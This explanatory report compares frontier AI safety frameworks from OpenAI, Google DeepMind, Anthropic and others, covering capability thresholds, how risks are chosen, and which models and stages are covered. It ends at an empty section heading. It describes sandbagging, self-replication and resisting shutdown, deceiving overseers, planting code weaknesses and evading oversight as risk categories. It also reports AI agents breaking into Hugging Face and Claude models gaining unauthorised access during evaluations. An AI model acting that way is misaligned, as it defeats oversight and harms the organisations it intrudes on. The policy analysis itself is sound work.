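# What voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks cover, and how they are read

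## What a frontier AI safety framework is

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that a company voluntarily publishes to describe how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced AI models at a given time. The frameworks cover a small number of risks, most of them large enough to threaten thousands of lives: a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out major cyberattacks, or speed up AI research until people can no longer supervise it.

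The documents have different names but similar basic designs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and calls them all "frontier AI safety policies".

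### The if-then structure

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. In each one, the company promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, called a capability threshold, stated protections will be in place before the company goes further. These protections, called safeguards, include filters on the model's answers, monitoring of how people use it, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere).

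For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capability and calls the lower one "High". A model reaches it when it can meaningfully help a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not count.

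OpenAI tests a model during development and before release to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring its answers to a public set of laboratory questions. Testers also have to draw out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a poorly prompted model looks safer than it is.

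Under OpenAI's framework, if a model has reached High, the company must protect it with security controls of a matching standard and must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes a recommendation on whether those safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

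The upper threshold, "Critical", describes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that, once connected to the right equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for this level, and under its framework it is to halt further development until it has.

In practice, it is seldom clear that the "if" condition has been met. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help create biological weapons. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. By August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model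 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was holding all work with Astra to its strictest security rules. Some training and testing met those rules, and a significant number of other workloads were paused. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed there.

### From one policy to twelve

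METR introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, and dates version 1.0 of its policy to September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company said it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It covered "catastrophic risk", by which OpenAI then meant hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. No model was near the levels it described. OpenAI later explained that it had wanted a guide for recognising progress in capability and planning how to respond to it. Google DeepMind issued version 1.0 of its framework on May 17, 2024, according to the chronology in *Google raises security to level 2+ for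 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, governments got a wider group of sixteen companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework of this kind. Four more companies joined later. The commitments left each company to write its own framework.

In an earlier edition of its comparison, METR counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025. Besides the three pioneers, they came from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The December 2025 edition lists the same twelve, as does METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The index also lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two of the twenty signatories are IBM, which summarised its existing AI governance,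 and Samsung, which wrote about AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither document as a framework.

Not all twelve frameworks consist of if-then commitments. METR finds capability thresholds in nine; the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none. Cohere, which sells to businesses, writes mainly about risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. Nine frameworks set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. All twelve address safeguards at release, accountability and future updates.

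Even these tallies depend on a reader's judgment. Between March and December 2025, METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight with the addition of Nvidia's. METR's index lists no update to Nvidia's framework since it was published, so METR seems to have read the same text differently.

### The current versions

Much of the journalism and research on frameworks covers versions that the companies have since replaced, so it helps to know which version was in force when. The table gives the first and newest listed versions of the three longest-standing frameworks.

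| Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.3, May 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 |

Anthropic revises its framework most often. It completely rewrote the framework in version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, and released three numbered updates, some of them small, by the end of May. In version 3.1, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research to clarify that doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities, after readers pointed out that it could also refer to researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, dated May 26, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

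OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three and the least settled. On August 18, 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and while Astra was close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates back to 2023. That is truer of the scale of High and Critical levels, which was already in the first version, than of the list of risks, which OpenAI redrew in 2025. On September 28, OpenAI published early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and said it was still working on a framework to codify them, so version 2 remains in force for now.

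Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 17, 2026, and was still the newest edition on the company's list in late September, according to Rijo. It introduced the Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier of warning levels beneath Google's main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. The lower tier is meant to catch significant but not severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, already assesses the new model against both tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

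In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which is easily confused with its Preparedness Framework. The new document explains how OpenAI's practices line up with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It is a compliance framework, a document a company writes to meet a law's requirements. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for this document, and as including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California.

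### What "voluntary" means

Frontier AI safety frameworks are voluntary in two senses. Nobody forced the company to publish one, and the company itself sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and amends the text when it sees fit.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed several places where it had not met the policy's full letter. The policy required evaluations every three months, for example, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. In the new version of the policy it lengthened the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The new interval may well be better, and Anthropic reported the lapse voluntarily, but the company that missed the deadline also set it, assessed the consequences of missing it and then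 extended it.

An amendment can also be easy to overlook. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its security standard for models with dangerous capabilities. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence, but the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in the public changelog.

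Companies have built some checks on themselves. Anthropic gives its staff a channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and forbids retaliation against those who use it. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. These arrangements make it harder to ignore the policy quietly, but they are voluntary, like the policy itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the central principle is trust because the company can change the contents at any time, and that readers should treat the document as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

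A published threshold gives employees, customers and journalists a definite standard to hold a company to. Some laws now add duties, such as California's, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Where no such law applies, a company that departs from its framework answers mainly to its own board and to public opinion.

### Three ways a framework can be narrow

A framework's scope is the set of risks, models, development stages and actors that its statements apply to. This scope is usually much narrower than the framework's title suggests.

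Frameworks cover a narrow set of risks. OpenAI's covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could cause such harm. The framework doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one person disastrous medical advice, though OpenAI's other policies may. Google likewise leaves risks that are not severe to its general AI Principles, as Rijo notes. Each company has its own criteria for including a risk.

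The frameworks also cover only some models and some stages of a model's life. A framework for frontier models may not apply to a company's smaller or older ones, and a safeguard may apply at only some stages. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes how the safeguards triggered by a High rating vary by risk area. A High rating in biology triggers security controls, plus safeguards against misuse if the model is going to outside users. A High rating in cybersecurity triggers both of those and, probably, protections against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A High rating in AI self-improvement triggers only security controls.

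The frameworks are also limited in how much they oblige companies to do. Companies promise some actions but only expect or recommend others. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that reaches Meta's critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. In the extracts that METR collected, xAI's framework outlines procedures that the company "may utilize". Google's security levels are recommendations. A table that shows only whether each framework includes a given element hides these differences.

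One sentence on the first page of OpenAI's framework contains all three limits: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards". This is narrower than a promise not to release dangerous AI, though a hurried reader could take it as one. It covers only models that cross a threshold in one of three tracked areas. It concerns deployment, so it does not by itself restrict training or every use inside the company. The rest of the sentence requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's own leadership decides whether they meet that standard.

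## How companies decide which risks to include

A company choosing risks for its framework first has to decide how bad an outcome must be to qualify. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition doesn't specify a time period, or whether many small incidents can together count as severe harm.

The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (3.4, effective July 8, 2026) defines "catastrophic risk" without using figures. The term refers generally to the worst harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses it in its plain meaning, not as any law defines it.

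An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. A cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage would count as a severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would be a catastrophe under Anthropic's only if it also destabilised something like the world's financial system.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, based on its own research and, where it thinks this appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If it concludes that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it may place the capability in either its Tracked Categories or its Research Categories. For Tracked Categories, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, measures models at each release the framework covers, and prepares safeguards in advance. For Research Categories, it mainly promises further study.

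A capability becomes a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that passes all five of these tests, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model, meaning a specific account of how the harm would come about, that reaches the bar for severe harm.
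4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI's "net new" test is easier to pass than its name suggests. An outcome counts as new if existing tools would not let the same kind of person produce it at the same scale and cost. A novice making a biological weapon would count, for example, even though such weapons already exist.

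OpenAI's last test is also easier to meet than it may appear, because a harm only has to be sudden or impossible to remedy, not both. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* shortened this to "irreversible", which would make the test stricter. For example, a cyberattack that shut down a country's electricity for a week would cause immediate economic losses, even though engineers could restore the supply. That attack could meet OpenAI's test but might not meet The Decoder's version.

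OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first, it prioritizes biology, where the potential harm is greater, and uses its biological evaluations as indicators of chemical risk too.

Self-improvement is the least obvious risk on the list, because faster AI research doesn't injure anyone by itself. OpenAI argues that research could accelerate until new capabilities appeared faster than its staff could identify and limit the dangers, including losing control of the system. It calls this risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable".

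OpenAI kept nuclear and radiological weapons on its tracked list until 2025 and now treats them as a Research Category. It accepts that a nuclear attack would be extremely severe. However, it says that much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that building a weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI doesn't specify which tests nuclear capability fails, but its explanation fits the measurability test best and, to some extent, the plausibility test.

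The other four Research Categories concern what a model might do without human direction:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, with no person directing it.
- Sandbagging is performing differently in safety tests than in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources.
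- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in the code that is meant to constrain the model.

OpenAI includes some Research Categories because they could defeat its other protections. For instance, a model that sandbags could make a biology evaluation worthless, so OpenAI plans to find a test that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A Research Category can therefore affect how OpenAI handles a model even without a High or Critical threshold of its own.

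### How Google DeepMind works back from harm

Google DeepMind starts with possible harms and works back to the model capabilities that could lead to them. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers a wide range of risks, using its own lists, its staff's expertise and outside research, and selects the domains where severe or significant harm seems most likely. In each domain, it analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. A Critical Capability Level is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. Google then runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to that level.

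Suppose the harm is an attack with a known pathogen. The attackers would have to obtain the pathogen, grow it and spread it. If small groups usually fail at growing it, a model that can solve their laboratory problems poses a danger that a model with only textbook knowledge of biology does not. An analyst who works backwards from the harm in this way can ignore most of a model's knowledge and test whether it can help with the step where attackers usually fail.

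The resulting thresholds are quite general. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, for example, contains no figure. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

Google applies this method in four domains: CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for automated AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers didn't intend). Google doesn't separately require that a risk be measurable or sudden, so it can include a domain where research is still young. It calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that the threshold may change substantially.

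Google has also defined two of its Tracked Capability Levels, which are its lower tier. One is for models whose help creates a material risk of CBRN attacks with significant but not severe consequences. The other is for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. These levels are easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are OpenAI's main list of risks.

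### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic explains its selection more briefly. It says it wants to keep its policy focused on the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive". Anthropic is mainly explaining there why the policy doesn't deal with every legal obligation, but it also refers readers with other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on how AI affects society.

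The resulting table has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic means weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

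Another threshold concerns misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings" and depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. An AI system crosses the threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model might therefore cross the threshold when it helps to train its successor but not when it answers customers' questions.

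The remaining threshold is for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research. It argues that this field suits the strengths of current systems, is easier to assess, and could quickly lead to all the other threats.

Listing a risk in the table has practical consequences. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains more than sixty pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings, with separate arguments about how well models can act covertly, how likely hidden misalignment is, and whether Anthropic's monitoring would catch it.

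### The three lists compared

The table shows where each risk appears in the current frameworks.

| Risk domain | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Critical level, plus a lower tracked level | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Part of the CBRN levels | No row of its own |
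| Cyberattack | Tracked Category | Critical level | No row |
| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | Two critical levels | Threshold, as part of automated research in key fields |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Several Research Categories | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Threshold for high-stakes settings |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Outside the framework | Critical level, marked exploratory | No row |

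All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. They disagree most about cyberattacks and manipulation.

OpenAI made its first Critical designation, for Astra, in cybersecurity, a risk that has no row in Anthropic's table. A cyberattack could still matter under Anthropic's four thresholds, for example if a misaligned model sabotaged the company's own systems. But a model that only made human hackers far more effective would not cross any of them.

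Anthropic's models can still cause harm in this area. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The intrusions were not catastrophes by Anthropic's definition, but they show that a company's list of catastrophic risks can be a poor guide to where its incidents will happen.

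Companies that include the same risk may measure it against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help to a novice with the tools available in 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a later baseline, a company counts more help as already available, so a new model must add more to reach the threshold. A company could therefore report that its model is below its weapons threshold even though the same model would be above a competitor's.

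Cohere and Nvidia also include less-than-catastrophic risks in their frameworks. Cohere's covers illegal discrimination, for example, though almost no individual case of it would be severe enough to meet OpenAI's severity test. Neither framework sets capability thresholds, so neither company has to decide how capable a model must be before such a risk calls for stronger protections.

### Four risks under OpenAI's tests

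The table applies the five tests to four risks: a novice making a known biological weapon, someone making sexual images of a person without their consent, a user becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and mass persuasion.

OpenAI itself has judged only some of these points. It tracks the biological risk, which implies that the risk passed every test, and it has explained that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. The table marks those judgments "OpenAI". The rest are inferences from the wording of the tests.

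| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice makes a known biological weapon | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) | Yes (OpenAI) |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Yes | Doubtful | No | Probably | No |
| Mass persuasion | Yes | Partly | No (OpenAI) | Doubtful | Doubtful |

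A risk that fails OpenAI's severity test also fails its plausibility test, because that test requires a plausible path to severe harm. The table leaves out this overlap to show what each test adds.

Fake intimate images meet several of OpenAI's criteria. The path to harm is obvious, and testers can check whether a model will produce such images. The victim suffers as soon as the images spread, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Whether the harm is net new is arguable, because people could make fake images before 2021, though it took more skill and time. The risk fails mainly on severity, since one case doesn't kill or gravely injure thousands of people. It could meet that criterion too if OpenAI counted psychological trauma as grave injury and added up all the victims.

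Emotional dependence more clearly fails the criteria for inclusion. It develops gradually, and a user can often recover with help or by leaving the product. It's also hard to measure before release, because the harm arises from months of conversation with a particular person. An evaluator can test whether a model flatters users or discourages them from seeing friends, but the results are only indirect evidence of what will happen to users.

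Persuasion is the hardest risk to decide on. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a model changes people's minds, but it's harder to predict the effect on a whole country. Propaganda is old, but a system that can produce it nonstop and adapt it to each listener is arguably new. Public opinion usually changes slowly and people can argue back, but an election happens on one day and its result is very hard to undo.

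The severity judgment is also open to challenge. OpenAI accepts an indirect path to harm for AI self-improvement, where the harm would come from whatever capabilities the faster research produced. Mass persuasion would also cause deaths only indirectly, for example by inciting violence or turning people against a vaccine, and OpenAI hasn't explained why it treats the two differently.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

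OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion on a scale whose top level was Critical. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that level's description of a model persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. He compares the High level below it to the skill of a "country-wide change agent".

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave; its restrictions on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

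In the framework itself, OpenAI added that many of the problems around persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it was contributing to such solutions by sitting on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and by supporting state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. It also promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

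OpenAI still addressed persuasion, but with a different kind of control. If persuasion had remained a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have had to measure it before each covered release and have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a model at the High level. Instead, OpenAI sets rules for models and users and investigates people who break them. None of these measures has a capability threshold, so OpenAI has not promised to hold a model back at any level of persuasive ability.

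The Decoder led its coverage of the new version with the five criteria and the new categories, and noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Mowshowitz criticised the removal of persuasion. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of the problem, and that other teams at OpenAI could handle moderate risks. But he argued that no society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks "long before they become problems".

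Mowshowitz's argument depends on whether a model could persuade almost anyone of anything. OpenAI could reply that nobody has shown a plausible path to such a model. But that would not explain why persuasion is also missing from the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that don't meet the five tests but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI mainly promises to keep studying those capabilities. To leave persuasion out of both groups, it has to believe that persuasion couldn't even contribute to severe harm, or that its other policies are enough.

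Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, in September 2025, when it added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. In the current version, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably result.

Google weighed considerations similar to OpenAI's, but used them to decide how strongly to protect the model against theft. It notes that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and concludes that very costly security isn't justified. OpenAI counts slowness against including a risk in the first place.

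OpenAI has since addressed persuasion in other documents. Its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a risk tier for harmful manipulation alongside those for cyberattack, CBRN and loss of control. A reader who knows only the Preparedness Framework would miss this. OpenAI also reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Two of them, honesty and human agency, bear on persuasion because models should be open about what they don't know and help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't fully meet the new version.

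The list of risks in the Preparedness Framework may also change. According to The Next Web, OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

### The case for a narrow list and the case against

Companies defend short lists mainly as a way to keep attention on the most severe risks. OpenAI writes that it set a high bar for inclusion so that these risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI consults on its risk assessments, also favours a narrow list. Each of OpenAI's Tracked Categories requires a threat model, a set of evaluations, and reports that senior staff have to review. If OpenAI tracked dozens of harms this way, its biology experts might get less of the leadership's time, and the reviews could become a formality.

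Risks also differ in how much companies can learn from experience. When a harm is common and limited, a company can study real cases after release and improve its rules. Intimate images are a clear example, because many cases already exist. A company can't do this with an engineered pandemic. OpenAI makes this point about net new risks, saying that experience is a good guide to existing dangers but that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

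The strictest measures in a framework would also be too severe for many harms. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating can halt a model's development. Few people would want development halted over the risk that some users might become too attached to a chatbot, since the company could change how the chatbot behaves instead.

The main objection is that some of the criteria have little to do with how much harm a risk could cause. Measurability, for example, depends on the state of research. OpenAI lacks the clearance to test for nuclear risk, but that doesn't make the risk any smaller. OpenAI still studies nuclear risk as a Research Category, but a company that dropped every risk it couldn't measure would be prepared only for the best-understood ones.

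The preference for sudden harms creates a similar problem. Mass surveillance could expand gradually, and so could people's dependence on AI for advice and company. Each step might look small and reversible, so the risk would fail the last test, which requires harm to be beyond remedy, for as long as a company could still easily act. Once the harm met that test, safeguards on a new model might achieve very little.

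Diffuse harms are also hard to fit into a definition written with disasters in mind. If AI-assisted fraud cost ten million people $20,000 each, the total would be $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm. But the losses would come from ten million separate crimes, perhaps committed over several years with the help of many companies' models, and it is unclear from OpenAI's definition whether they would count as severe harm.

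The companies say other policies deal with these harms. Anthropic has its Usage Policy, Google has its AI Principles, and OpenAI has the Model Spec and its usage rules. This division of labour is reasonable if those policies are strong enough for the harms assigned to them. A rule against political manipulation can work well against a campaign that openly breaks it, but it works less well if nobody has checked before release how much more persuasive the new model is than the last one.

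Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation is one way to include a risk before the science is ready. But the threshold applies only in "identified high stakes contexts", and testers can't determine whether a model has crossed it until Google decides which contexts those are and how large a change in belief is substantial. Google could therefore keep manipulation on its list for years without ever having to act on it.

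## Which models and stages of development are covered

Once a company has chosen which risks to cover, it has to decide which models to check for them and how early in a model's life the safeguards must be in place. A model may exist for months before any customer can use it. During that time, someone could steal it, staff could come to rely on it, and it could cause harm on its own.

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release. It also includes significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that only its staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. Unlike some laws, the framework doesn't base coverage on how much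 computing power went into training.

Google's definition of a frontier model requires, among other things, that the model's general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the dangers of every model it has released but only some of those it uses internally.

### From training to release

Suppose a company is training a model that is becoming good at both biology and hacking. The table gives the main requirements at each stage.

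| Stage | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Security controls at High; further safeguards at Critical | Security for the weights at a Critical Capability Level | Risk Reports explain decisions to continue |
| Testing | Before every covered deployment | Before first external release | Results in Risk Reports |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misalignment at High in cybersecurity, if use is large-scale | Review of high-risk uses, for AI research and misalignment only | Published analysis of some models |
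| Public release | Safeguards against misuse at High in biology or cybersecurity | Review of remaining risk for any threshold reached | Protections against chemical and biological misuse |

During training, the main concern is theft. OpenAI requires its security controls for High models from this stage on. For models that reach Critical, or that it forecasts will, OpenAI also requires other safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

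OpenAI promises to test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. A model that improved unexpectedly could cross a threshold before anyone tested it.

Once a model reaches a critical level, Google makes security for its weights a condition of further development. It can accept less security than it recommends, for example if its protection matches what other developers give similar models. Further development does not depend on its other safeguards, such as filters and account bans. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks.

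To test a model properly, OpenAI has to make it more dangerous. Its testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most powerful settings and the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The framework's section on evaluation explains how to draw out a model's abilities, but not how to contain the model during these tests.

Google runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if internal reviewers accept the remaining risk. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment.

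Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in October 2024, dealt with testing more directly. Its ASL-3 Deployment Standard set out protections for models that could, for example, help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic required systems for general release to withstand intensive attempts to break their safeguards, but required access controls and monitoring instead for internal use and safety testing.

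The companies differ most on internal use. Google requires no special safeguards against misuse when only its employees use a model, even if the model has reached the threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks. For automated AI research and misalignment, it requires a review before "high-risk" internal use, meaning work that could enable a severe threat. Its examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. Using the same model to summarise meetings would presumably not require a review.

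OpenAI also does not require misuse safeguards until external release. Its main requirement for internal use is the misalignment clause for High cybersecurity capability. Critics disputed what that clause means in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic mainly promises to report on internal use. A Risk Report must include an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition. The requirement doesn't cover an internal model whose only added risk is that it is better at helping people make biological weapons.

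If Anthropic identifies a significantly riskier internal model between Risk Reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic identifies the higher risk, so its staff may have used the model for some time before the public learns of it. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

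The requirements are most extensive for public release. Google's reviewers have to find the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, they also need a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the severe risk far enough. Anthropic maintains its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also publishes an extra analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed.

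### When a changed model needs new tests

Companies keep changing their models after release, and repeating every test each time would be impractical. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how it deploys the model means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Examples could include letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) or publishing its weights. In both cases the model is the same at first, but people can do more with it.

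OpenAI also covers incremental updates and distilled models (usually smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if their capability rises unexpectedly and significantly. If the original model was below the High threshold, a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This is sensible for compressed copies, which seldom gain abilities. Fine-tuning can add skills, however, so the rule is less reassuring there and depends heavily on OpenAI noticing the increase.

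Google carries out another full assessment if a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. To decide whether a full assessment is needed, it does lighter checks after each round of post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model's behaviour and skills. These checks use the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks.

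Google compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Small gains therefore add up, and Google can't exempt a model forever just because each update is small. But the lighter checks may miss a specific skill that general benchmarks don't measure, such as troubleshooting work with a pathogen. Google may add short automated tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't promise to do so every time.

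Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. The current version relies instead on regular Risk Reports and on Anthropic's judgment that a model is significantly more capable or riskier than those it has already analysed. An outsider could in principle check the older rule more easily, although a fixed multiple of computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

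### Which attackers the safeguards leave out

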